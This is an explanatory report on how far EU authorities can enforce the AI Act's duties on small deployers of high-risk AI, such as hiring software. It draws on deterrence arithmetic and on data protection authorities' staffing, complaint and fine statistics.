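# Can regulators enforce AI rules against many small deployers?

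## Who must follow AI rules, who checks, and what it takes to be caught

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reprints both definitions.

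Providers have to make themselves known to sell anything, but deployers don't. Shops, schools, clinics, landlords and town halls are all deployers once they use AI for work, and most of them are small. EU lawmakers noted in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), that most companies in the Union are small or medium-sized. These many users of AI, none large enough to draw attention by itself, can be called *diffuse deployers*. A duty on them has little force unless a public authority can find out who ignores it.

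### One firm and its hiring software

A haulage company with 40 employees and a turnover of €6 million a year might advertise an office job, receive 300 applications, and pay a vendor a monthly fee for software that reads and ranks the CVs. A manager might then look at only the top 15. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a *high-risk AI system*, the category with the heaviest duties the Act imposes short of a ban.

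The vendor is the provider and the haulage company is the deployer. Article 26 of the Act contains most of the deployer's duties. In the version on the European Commission's page *Article 26*, the haulage company must:

- use the software according to the vendor's instructions;
- give the job of human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
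- monitor how the software performs, and if it seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using it and tell the vendor and the authority;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the vendor first and then to the authority;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and tell staff and their representatives before using such a system on employees;
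- cooperate with the authorities.

Very little of this requires technical skill, but it takes time, and in a firm of 40 people the person responsible for hiring often also does the payroll.

The reporting duty covers serious incidents, which the Act defines to include deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and any breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. So if the software marks down women in a way that breaks EU discrimination law, the haulage company must report itself.

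Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes whom the system could harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The haulage company is exempt, but a bank that scores loan applicants must write an assessment, though it may reuse parts of the data protection assessment already required by EU privacy law.

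The vendor has more to do. Under Article 16, which Eduverse reprints in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, it must put the product through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's technical requirements) before selling it, draw up a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, register the product in an EU database and correct faults. It also needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. Vendors of hiring software do the conformity assessment themselves, so no independent body has to examine the CV software before it reaches the haulage company.

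An official can look up the product and its vendor in the database, but not the haulage company, because among deployers only public authorities have to register.

Many deployers seem not to know that they have duties. An adviser who prepares companies for the EU AI Act describes a recurring belief among deployers that Article 26 is the vendor's responsibility (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff). This is one person's impression from client work, though firms that pay for advice are presumably better informed than firms that don't.

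Now suppose the haulage company cancels its subscription, and an employee pastes the CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. Under Article 25, anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker does not have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. On a strict reading, the haulage company would then need a conformity assessment and a CE mark because one employee used a chatbot to rank CVs. A small firm probably would not work this out unaided, and an official probably would not notice the failure.

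### The dates now in force

Lawmakers changed the start date for high-risk duties in July, but many guides still give the old one, 2 August 2026. The IAPP article also gave that date, but noted that lawmakers might change it. The table follows the amended Articles 111 and 113, which Eduverse reprints in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and takes the two high-risk dates from the Digital Omnibus.

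| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; measures to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; provisions on national authorities; most provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including transparency duties and market surveillance |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
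| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, the haulage company has no obligations under Article 26. It must already support its staff's AI literacy, but the Digital Omnibus softened that duty so that no firm has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. It may not use software that reads employees' emotions at work. EU privacy law applies in full to its applicants' data.

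Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that providers need were late, and so were the national authorities. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name those authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note).

Older products get a further exemption, which may matter more than the new dates. If the vendor lawfully sold even one copy of the same type and model before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling that product, and customers can go on using it, without the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection in 2030. The exemption works well enough for a machine that leaves the factory finished, but hiring software is usually an online service that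 the vendor updates all year, and the Digital Omnibus sets no threshold for how large an update must be to count as significant. An inspector who wants to know whether the haulage company should be keeping logs will first have to find out when the product went on sale and what has changed since, which only the vendor can tell her.

### How a case runs

Market surveillance means checks by public authorities on products already on sale or in use. The EU has long relied on it for ordinary goods, and the AI Act extends it to software. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025), a legal commentary, explains that the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 fills every gap that the AI Act leaves, so officials get their powers from both laws. The Commission's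 AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models and also supervises some AI systems, but national authorities still supervise the ordinary customers of those systems.

A case can begin with a complaint from any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach. The European Commission, in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, calls complaints from individuals essential to effective enforcement. A case can also begin with an incident report from a vendor or deployer, or with a tip from another public body, such as one that handles discrimination. The authority can also open an *own-initiative investigation*, which needs no complaint, or run a *sweep*, a planned check of many organisations on one question at about the same time.

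The European Commission's page *Article 79* sets out the formal procedure. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to consider that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system does not have to be high-risk. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou reproduce the passage of the Act's preamble under which authorities may act against any AI system that presents a risk. An official could therefore open a file on CV software today, but few of the Act's duties would apply to it until December 2027.

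The authority then evaluates the system against every requirement that applies to it. What officials may demand depends on whom they ask. Under Article 74 (European Commission, *Article 74*), the vendor must give full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. It must hand over source code only if the authority needs the code to judge conformity and has exhausted the other tests or found them insufficient. The 2019 regulation also lets authorities enter business premises, inspect without notice, buy samples under a cover identity and demand details of a product's distribution network. Demanding those details is probably the easiest way to find the haulage company, since the vendor has a list of paying customers.

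There is less to collect at the haulage company: the logs, the notice to applicants, the name of the person who oversees the software and some evidence that they do so. If the firm rejects an applicant in January and she complains in August, it may already have lawfully deleted the logs that recorded her ranking.

If the system fails the evaluation, the authority orders the responsible company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. For software, a recall can mean switching it off for customers. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system on the national market and informs the Commission and the other member states. If neither the Commission nor any member state objects within three months (30 days for prohibited practices), the measure counts as justified.

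This procedure suits faulty products. If the CV software discriminates, one order to the vendor can get it fixed for every customer. But if the software works as intended and the haulage company lets it reject people without human review, there is no product to withdraw, and the authority has to deal with each such firm separately.

### What a fine can cost

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows that the middle band covers breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment depends on national rules.

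The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. The haulage company's maximum under Article 26 is therefore 3% of €6 million, or €180,000, while a group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for the same breach. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower maximum to companies somewhat above medium size, except for prohibited practices. Member states must also consider small firms' economic viability when penalising them, and may provide for warnings instead of fines.

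### The arithmetic of getting caught

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about deterrence in 1968. A firm that ignores a rule faces an expected penalty

E = p × F

where p is the chance that an authority detects the breach within a year and F is the penalty that follows. A firm that cares only about money will comply if E is larger than C, the yearly cost of complying.

The chance p has parts of its own. Call i the chance that the authority inspects the firm on its own plan, and c the chance that somebody complains and the authority follows it up. Either way, the officials who look will recognise the breach only with some probability v. As long as i and c are small,

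p ≈ v × (i + c)

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 firms in a country screen applicants with software and the authority inspects 50 of them a year, so i is 0.5%. If c is also 0.5% and officials spot half of the breaches they look at, p is about 0.5%. Even at the maximum fine of €180,000, the haulage company's expected penalty is then €900 a year. If proper oversight and record-keeping take an employee two days a month at €300 a day, compliance costs €7,200 a year. Compliance would be cheaper only if p rose above 4%, eight times its level here, or above 36% with a more ordinary fine of €20,000.

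Lawmakers have deliberately kept fines (F) low for small firms, and a fine that closes a haulage company over missing logs would be hard to defend. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the probability of being caught (p).

The value of c depends on how visible a breach is to outsiders, and breaches of Article 26 are hard to see. Applicants are the people most likely to complain, but those who aren't told about the software usually don't know it exists. A firm that breaks the duty to inform therefore also hides its other breaches. Outsiders cannot tell from a rejection letter whether a manager reads the lowest-ranked CVs or whether the firm keeps its logs.

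The formula is a rough guide to behaviour. Firms respond to the chance of detection they perceive, so one well-publicised fine can deter thousands of others that no official will ever visit. Many firms follow rules out of habit or because a customer's contract requires it. Others have never heard of Article 26, so F does not affect them, whatever its value. The formula is more useful for comparing enforcement systems, because p, averaged over all the organisations that break a rule, is the *detection rate*, the share of rule-breakers that an authority finds in a given period.

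### Capacity, powers and willingness

An authority may find few breaches because it lacks capacity, powers or the willingness to use them. An authority short of staff, money or skill builds up a backlog and rarely inspects companies on site. One with weak powers cannot make companies hand over documents when they refuse. An unwilling authority may have both staff and powers but still close case after case with only a friendly letter.

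The AI Act gives authorities ample powers on paper, as the list of what officials may demand shows. Article 70, reprinted on the European Commission's page *Article 70*, also requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources suffice, but the article sets no minimum budget or number of staff. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, takes deep expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

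Willingness is the hardest of the three to legislate for. The Act requires authorities to be independent and impartial but also invites them to advise small firms. An inspector with a free afternoon can use it to help ten companies or investigate one. Both are legitimate, but only the investigation directly raises p.

### Why data protection is the nearest precedent

No authority has yet enforced Article 26, so any estimate of p has to come from comparable laws. The closest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It places broad duties on almost every organisation that holds information about people, and most of these millions of organisations are small. National data protection authorities enforce it by handling complaints, investigating and issuing fines that can rise with turnover. The two laws also overlap, since the GDPR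 already covers the haulage company's CVs. To supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, member states must appoint either the data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence. That rule does not cover hiring, so the haulage company may answer to a telecoms regulator for its software and to the data protection authority for its CVs.

In some ways the AI Act is easier to enforce than the GDPR. Far fewer organisations use high-risk AI than hold personal data, so with equal staff, regulators could inspect a larger share of them. The AI Act also lets authorities act against a vendor, whose fix can reach every customer, while the GDPR places most of the responsibility on the organisation that decides how to use the data.

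Others point the opposite way. A data protection authority must handle every complaint it receives, and a complainant whom it ignores can go to court. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities need only take complaints into account. People also tend to notice privacy breaches, such as an unwanted marketing email or a camera over the till, more readily than a ranking inside hiring software. Under the GDPR's *one-stop shop*, one lead authority handles a cross-border case and consults the others. Marcelin contrasts this with the AI Act, which splits enforcement between national authorities and the Commission, and reports researchers' concern that the strong national element could make enforcement uneven.

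Experience may matter more than any of these in the early years. Most data protection authorities existed long before the GDPR and already had trained staff, earlier decisions to build on and a public that knew where to complain. Many of the offices now taking on enforcement of the AI Act have never supervised software used to judge people.

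## Money and staff at Europe's data protection authorities

Every term in the estimate of a firm's chance of being caught, p ≈ v × (i + c), depends on staff. An authority with more people can plan more inspections (i) and follow up more complaints (c). Staff who understand software will recognise more of the breaches they look at (v). Data protection authorities have been recruiting for the GDPR since it took effect in 2018, so their budgets and headcounts are a good guide to what governments will pay for this kind of supervision.

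### What the authorities have

Ireland's authority, the Data Protection Commission, received €29.1 million of public money for 2025 and ended the year with 295 employees, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). France's authority, the CNIL, had €30.2 million and the equivalent of 303 full-time employees, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The CNIL spends €26 million of its budget on pay and more than 87% of the remaining €4.2 million on fixed costs, which leaves about €500,000 a year for new projects.

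The French and Irish data protection authorities are almost the same size, although France has more than ten times as many inhabitants. Ireland needs a large authority because many big technology companies run their European business from there, and under the one-stop shop the Irish authority leads the cross-border cases against them.

The table compares staff with complaints in six countries. The Irish and French figures come from the two annual reports, and Spain's complaint figure comes from its authority, the AEPD. The other complaint figures come from the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), the national authorities' joint body, collected the other headcounts through a questionnaire.

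| Country | Staff | Complaints in a year | Complaints per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 295 (2025) | 3,385 (2025) | 11 |
| Germany, all authorities | 1,046 (2022) | 32,300 (2022) | 31 |
| France | 303 (2025) | 20,150 (2025) | 67 |
| Netherlands | 174 (2022) | 13,133 (2022) | 76 |
| Spain | 245 (2023) | 30,931 (2025) | 126 |
| Italy | 148 (2022) | 30,880 (2022) | 209 |

Spain's ratio is probably too high, because it divides 2025 complaints by 2023 staff. If the AEPD has grown by a fifth since then, the ratio would be 105 complaints per employee. The Dutch, German and Italian authorities have grown, and expected to have 260, 1,095 and 178 staff respectively in 2024.

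The authorities also count complaints differently. Ireland logged 16,160 new cases in 2025, including requests for advice. It passed 3,385 on to formal complaint handling. Counting every case would raise the Irish ratio from 11 to 55. Italy's 209 may partly reflect a broad definition of a complaint.

"Employee" in the table means everyone on the payroll, including press officers and IT staff. At the CNIL, 13% of the staff, or about 39 people, work in the directorate for complaints and individual rights. The CNIL dealt with 18,123 complaints in 2025. If that directorate handled all of them, each person closed about 460, which allows a little under half a working day per complaint.

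Authorities in the smallest countries receive fewer complaints but have the same duties as larger ones. Liechtenstein's authority, which applies the GDPR although the country is outside the EU, received 40 complaints in 2022, and Iceland's received 140. Each must still investigate, advise lawmakers, inform the public and sit on the joint board. According to the European Commission, smaller authorities say their size keeps them from taking a full part in the board's work.

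### How complaints crowd out investigations

Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) held 70 interviews with staff of the data protection authorities in all 27 member states about how they cope. At most authorities it spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and an official in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions. It published the results in 2024 without naming the interviewees or their countries.

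The chain of events described across the interviews begins with the duty to handle every complaint. Article 57 of the GDPR limits this duty only with the words "to the extent appropriate". Some interviewees said that people increasingly go to court over late answers, which takes up more of the authority's time and money.

Complaints are easy to file, so their number grows faster than the staff. One official reported 80% more claims within two years. Many complaints concern minor matters, but staff have to read each one to find that out. Backlogs form, and managers assign more people to clear them.

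Data protection authorities tend to cut work that nobody outside is waiting for. Interviewees said they had cut back on public information, advice to lawmakers and companies, and own-initiative investigations. In two member states, high travel costs confined investigations to the capital. If the haulage company is in a provincial town in one of those countries, officials are unlikely ever to visit its office.

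For diffuse deployers, losing own-initiative investigations matters more than losing other work. According to the European Commission, authorities regard these investigations as particularly important because people may not know about many breaches. For such breaches, c is already close to zero, and without own-initiative work i also falls towards zero.

Data protection authorities together receive over 100,000 complaints a year, but they launched only about 20,000 own-initiative investigations from May 2018 to late 2023, or roughly 3,600 a year.

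Interviewees have an interest in describing their employer as short of money, and FRA did not check their statements, but outside reviews reached similar conclusions. A 2021 staff audit by Lithuania's Ministry of Justice found that the country's data protection authority would need twice as many people to do everything the GDPR requires. Three studies commissioned by the Dutch Ministry of Justice confirmed that the Dutch authority had financial difficulties.

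The claim that complaints force authorities to give up investigating is more doubtful. Hungary's authority, with about 120 staff, launched 3,332 own-initiative investigations in the same period, more than twice as many as France's authority, which has over twice the staff. The two surely count investigations differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that priorities matter too. At two authorities, legal officers told FRA that they lacked the resources to open certain investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. The Commission points out that authorities may decide how to divide resources among their tasks, and that many have found ways to save time on complaints, such as automation, friendly settlements and grouping similar cases.

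The duty to handle complaints puts heavy pressure on inspections, but a well-organised authority can relieve some of it. Denmark's authority mapped its internal procedures, removed wasted steps and cut its handling time from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. It used the time saved for more advisory and awareness work. The authorities' record on fines makes it easier to judge how far a lack of will adds to the shortage of staff.

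### Why technical recruits are scarce

Most complaints need a lawyer or a caseworker. An inspector examining CV software also has to understand how it ranks people and check whether its logs are complete, and few authorities have many people who can do that. Interviewees in almost ten member states told FRA that their authorities had too few IT experts, and one authority had two.

The directorate for technology, innovation and artificial intelligence at France's CNIL employs 11% of the authority's staff, about 33 people. It includes a research laboratory, economic analysts and a six-person AI unit, which the CNIL set up in 2023 and says it must strengthen. A separate department runs the CNIL's own computers. In 2025, Ireland's authority held recruitment competitions for regulatory technologists at two grades, and others for lawyers and legal analysts.

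Interviewees mentioned pay more often than any other obstacle. IT specialists can earn more in private companies, and national rules sometimes prevent an authority from raising its offer. One interviewee complained that some other public agencies were allowed to pay their specialists more.

Recruitment rules make the problem worse. Several authorities have to hire through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. They then train these recruits on the job, which makes them attractive to other employers. At least eight authorities have lost IT specialists to the private sector after training them. One official said that new staff, especially lawyers, often leave within three or four years. Generalists hired through the competitions also leave, for public bodies that better suit their education. An authority can therefore pay for training every year without gaining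 expertise.

This shortage lowers v in the formula. An inspector can visit the haulage company and still miss the breach by accepting the vendor's brochure as proof that the software is fair. Several interviewees said that authorities were mostly unprepared to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI systems. One authority, short of legal expertise, answered almost every question about new technology by referring organisations to the joint board's guidelines.

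These interviews ended in mid-2023, and French and Irish recruitment suggests that the better-funded authorities have improved since then. The pay gap remains, however, and the AI Act will increase demand for the same specialists, because vendors of high-risk systems and the new market surveillance authorities both need them to prepare or review technical documentation.

### Ireland in 2025

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has grown quickly, but its workload has grown faster. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and closed 11,734, an increase of 12%. New cases exceeded closed cases by 4,426, compared with 581 the year before.

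The authority accepted 3,385 formal complaints in 2025 and closed 2,569, but 1,691 of those it closed dated from earlier years. By the end of December it had closed only 878 of that year's complaints, about a quarter.

Part of the increase comes from chatbots. In the annual report's foreword, chairperson Des Hogan writes that many people used AI to make their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. The authority also warns that using AI tools to write a complaint often leads to inaccurate or invalid requests. According to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026), the authority was on course to receive more than 20,000 complaints in 2026, and about a quarter of its 295 employees deal directly with complaints. That is about 74 people, so the 2025 intake came to some 218 cases each.

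Of the complaints under the GDPR, 42% concerned people's requests to see the data an organisation holds about them. Most of these arose from another grievance, such as a soured relationship with an employer, a dispute about money or poor customer service. Complaints direct officials to organisations that have angered someone, so they may miss an organisation whose careless use of software goes unnoticed by the people it affects.

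The authority's site visits follow the same pattern. It made 13 in 2025, to organisations that had ignored a complaint inquiry or a request from an individual. Officials visited restaurants, a doctor's surgery, a solicitor's office and several sole traders, the kind of small organisation that is hard to monitor from outside. Some had gone out of business, and others cooperated once somebody had explained the law to them. The visits seem to have worked, but each took place only after a person had written to the business or the authority.

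The authority's staff grew by 51% in three years, from 196 employees at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026. The growth came partly from better retention. In 2022 the authority hired 45 people and lost 45, whereas in 2025 it hired 66 and lost 22.

In 2025 the authority's funding rose by about €1 million, or less than 4%, while its headcount rose by 18%. It has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018 but keeps none of the money, which goes to the state once a court confirms a fine.

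Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the government for an extra €10 million, about a third of its budget, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). It expected EU laws on artificial intelligence, political advertising and complaints procedure to increase its workload massively. It also compared the 280 people and €29.4 million it had for all of its work with the 270 staff and €55 million the European Commission had just for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Irish authority chose a comparison that helped its case, but the European Commission was still spending almost twice as much per employee.

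France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expected to gain ten posts in 2025 under a five-year plan but got six. It got none for 2026, although the government intends to give it a large part of the work of enforcing the AI Act.

### Whether budgets have kept pace

Governments have increased funding for GDPR enforcement. The Commission's first evaluation, in 2020, found that staff across the authorities had grown by 42% and budgets by 49%. The Commission reports further growth between 2020 and 2024: all but two authorities gained staff, with increases above 25% in 14 member states, and all but one had a larger budget, with increases above 50% in 13. France's CNIL grew by about half, from 200 full-time equivalents in 2018 to 303 in 2025.

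Complaints grew even faster. In France they rose by 65% between 2022 and 2025, while staff rose by 12%, so complaints per employee went from 45 to 67. In Spain complaints doubled over the same period. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, had 218 staff in 2022 and would have needed about 446 in 2025 to keep the same number of complaints per employee.

In Germany, complaints in 2025 rose by 58% in Hesse and by more than 67% in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to the BvD's *Mehr Beschwerden, mehr Datenpannen, immer mehr Komplexität* (2026). The BvD represents data protection officers and was arguing against cutting their role, so it had reason to pick the steepest figures. Other regional authorities report somewhat smaller increases. Berlin's received 50% more submissions (BlnBDI, *Zahl der Datenschutzeingaben um 50 Prozent gestiegen*, 2026), and Schleswig-Holstein's total rose by 40%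 (ULD, 2026). The German authorities together had expected to grow by 20% in the four years to 2024.

The late rise in submissions partly excuses the governments. Schleswig-Holstein received 1,464 submissions in 2021, about 1,340 in each of the next two years, 1,628 in 2024 and 2,276 in 2025. A finance ministry planning in 2022 would have seen no reason to prepare for such an increase. Berlin's authority names AI chatbots as one cause, because they make the authorities more visible to the public.

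If chatbots are a large part of the cause, money alone is unlikely to close the gap. Chatbots let people write long complaints with almost no effort, but an official still has to work out what each one is about. Authorities may be able to automate some of the sorting, as Spain's already does to separate serious complaints from minor ones. The number of complaints may overstate the extra work, since a weak one written by a chatbot can take less time to close than a real dispute, but it also excludes work on new duties under other EU laws.

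In 2023, 23 data protection authorities told the EDPB that they had too few staff. Only six member states told FRA that staffing was sufficient, although most interviewees agreed that their budgets had grown.

French figures also allow a rough estimate of the staff time inspections take. The CNIL carried out 323 in 2025, on site, online, through documents or at hearings. Its directorate for inspections and sanctions has 18% of the staff, about 55 people, so each inspection takes roughly a sixth of one person's working year on average, including any penalty proceedings that follow.

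At that rate, the 50 inspections a year in the invented example of 10,000 firms with hiring software would occupy about eight people. Short written checks would take less staff time but reveal less. If complaints were as rare as in the example, the authority would have to make 750 inspections a year to make compliance cheaper for the haulage company than risking a maximum fine. That would take about 127 people, more than two-fifths of the CNIL's staff, to supervise a single use of AI.

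## Whom data protection authorities fine, and how often

Under the GDPR, an authority that finds a breach can warn, reprimand, give orders, ban a use of data or impose a fine. The EDPB, the authorities' joint board, gives the fullest recent count of fines in *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025. The report's table covers the 27 EU member states and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the GDPR. The 30 countries' figures add up to 2,161 fines worth €1.161 billion.

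### The fines of 2025

| Country | Fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,400 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €139,500 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €78,800 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Poland | 32 | €15.3 million | €479,000 |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
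| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| 21 other countries | 380 | €17.6 million | €46,300 |
| All 30 | 2,161 | €1,161 million | €537,000 |

Slovakia, Germany, Spain and Italy issued 72% of the fines, and Ireland and France accounted for 88% of the total amount fined. Half of the 30 countries each issued five or fewer fines that year, for a total of 47.

Average fines are misleading where one case is much larger than the rest. Germany's federal authority fined one telecommunications company €45 million in two parts, while the other 497 German fines average about €6,300. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million and the Department of Social Protection €550,000, and its other two fines total €223,000.

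The total in the EDPB's text, €1,145,760,374, is about €15.2 million lower than the one in its table. The gap equals Poland's €15,338,842 minus the Czech total of €141,000, so somebody probably entered the Czech amount for Poland when adding up. The table's total is almost certainly right, because Poland Insight's *Poland's Data Protection Authority Fines Organizations Nearly PLN 64.5m in 2025* (2026) also reports 32 Polish fines, and PLN 64.5 million is roughly €15 million. The lower total has still spread, for instance to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*.

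Slovakia and Ireland have about the same population but enforce data protection law in opposite ways. Slovakia's authority issues hundreds of fines small enough for a village council to pay easily. Ireland's authority completed four large inquiries in 2025, according to *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. A small Irish organisation that breaks the law can expect a letter or perhaps a visit, but rarely a fine.

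If the 30 countries have 30 million businesses and public bodies, a round figure, the authorities issue about one fine a year for every 14,000 organisations. If the haulage company ran the same risk as everyone else, the expected cost of a €20,000 fine would be €1.44 a year. A firm that breaks the law runs a higher risk, but even a hundredfold increase would raise the expected cost to only €144 a year.

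### Who pays the small fines

The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines, and its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) reviews them by sector. In hotels, restaurants and bars, unlawful video surveillance is by far the most common reason for a fine, and most cases concern single establishments or small operators. Authorities fine landlords and property managers for intrusive cameras, illegal sound recording and posting tenants' details on hallway notice boards. Private individuals and associations receive many small fines, above all in Spain, and mostly for cameras.

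The EDPB describes a few such cases. A sole trader in Slovenia who let out rooms paid a €16,000 fine over a camera in a rental apartment. The Bulgarian municipality of Kyustendil paid €2,556 for keeping copies of the identity documents of seven people who wanted access passes or parking. A school in Luxembourg received a reprimand and four orders to change its video surveillance, but no fine.

Neighbours, guests and employees can see a camera and photograph it, so complaints are frequent. An official with no technical training can often tell from the photograph and the missing notice that something is wrong. The haulage company is therefore much more likely to be fined for a camera over its yard than for how it uses its hiring software.

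Slovakia's fines also concern breaches that outsiders can check. Public bodies there publish their contracts in a central online register that anyone can search. According to *Správa o stave ochrany osobných údajov za rok 2025*, the annual report of the Slovak authority (Úrad na ochranu osobných údajov), a large number of anonymous submissions in 2025 pointed to contracts, mostly from municipalities, in which officials had failed to black out personal data. The authority had to reorganise staff and procedures so that the submissions would not paralyse its other departments. It opened 876 proceedings that year, 86% more than in 2024. The register probably explains much of why Slovakia ranks first in the European table.

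When many small bodies share a supplier, a regulator may fine the supplier instead of them. After a data breach affecting 42 municipalities, Latvia's authority reprimanded the municipalities and ordered improvements, but fined their IT supplier, ZZ DATS, €300,000. That was more than nine-tenths of the total value of Latvia's fines in 2025.

The EDPB example closest to the AI Act's concerns comes from Hamburg. A finance company let an algorithm reject credit card applications with no human involved, and several of the people it refused had good credit ratings. The company did not properly explain the decisions when these customers asked, and Hamburg's authority fined it €492,000. The customers knew they had been refused and had a legal right to ask why, but few rejected job applicants would know what to ask about.

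### Complaints, tips and inspections

Data protection authorities overwhelmingly fine small organisations after a prompt from outside, such as a complaint. CMS calls complaints one of the most important practical drivers of GDPR enforcement. In 2025 the Spanish authority received 30,931 complaints and 1,118 cross-border cases from its counterparts abroad, and opened 14 procedures on its own initiative, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD registered 30,931 complaints, 64% more*. Only about one new case in 2,300 was therefore opened on its own initiative. A single procedure can cover many organisations, but 14 are still very few for a country of nearly 50 million people.

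The Spanish authority, the AEPD, writes in its *Memoria Anual 2025* that it wants to move from a reactive model to a more proactive one. It has begun piloting AI systems to support compliance campaigns and is exploring automated checks in fields where it could inspect without a complaint. Automated checks could raise *i* with little effort for breaches that show on a website, but they would reveal much less from outside about what a firm does with its applicants' CVs.

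Slovakia's figures suggest a more active authority, but this is probably due in part to how it classifies proceedings. Of the 876 proceedings opened in 2025, 171 began with an application from the person affected, 51 with a tip from somebody else and 13 with the result of an inspection. The other 641 began with the authority's own suspicion. These probably include many of the anonymous submissions about contracts, because the authority names those contracts as one of its two most frequent subjects and 51 tips are too few to account for so many submissions. If so, the authority formally started those proceedings, but someone else had found the breach. Hungary's high number of own-initiative investigations may reflect a similar way of counting.

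Slovak inspectors completed 55 inspections in 2025 and found breaches in 37. They carried out 32 to gather facts for colleagues' open cases, seven because of a suspicion, and 16 under the annual plan. The plan regularly includes state databases such as the Schengen Information System, which border and police authorities share. Nine inspections concerned such databases, which may have left seven planned inspections for everyone else. Almost half of the 55 inspections dealt only with cameras.

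The GDPR also requires organisations to report most of their own data breaches to the authority. Slovakia's authority received 177 notifications in 2025, and Ireland's received 6,521. Multinationals based in Ireland explain part of the gap, but almost half of the Irish notifications concerned data sent to the wrong recipient, a mistake any office can make. The Slovak authority reports that smaller organisations often don't know about the duty, and that those that do notify tend to send a few lines without details. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the haulage company to report serious incidents in much the same way, so the authority should expect very few reports from firms of that size.

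### What the 1.3% figure measures

*Data Protection Day* (2025), by the Austrian campaign group noyb, reports that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. noyb, which files GDPR complaints against large companies, calculated this figure from European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statistics by dividing the number of fines by the number of cases, including both complaints and own-initiative investigations. The news site PPC Land later wrongly presented the percentage as an EDPB statistic.

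Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria (4.19%) and Cyprus (3.12%). The Netherlands had the lowest, 0.03%, and the rates in France (0.10%), Poland (0.18%) and Ireland (0.26%) were also low.

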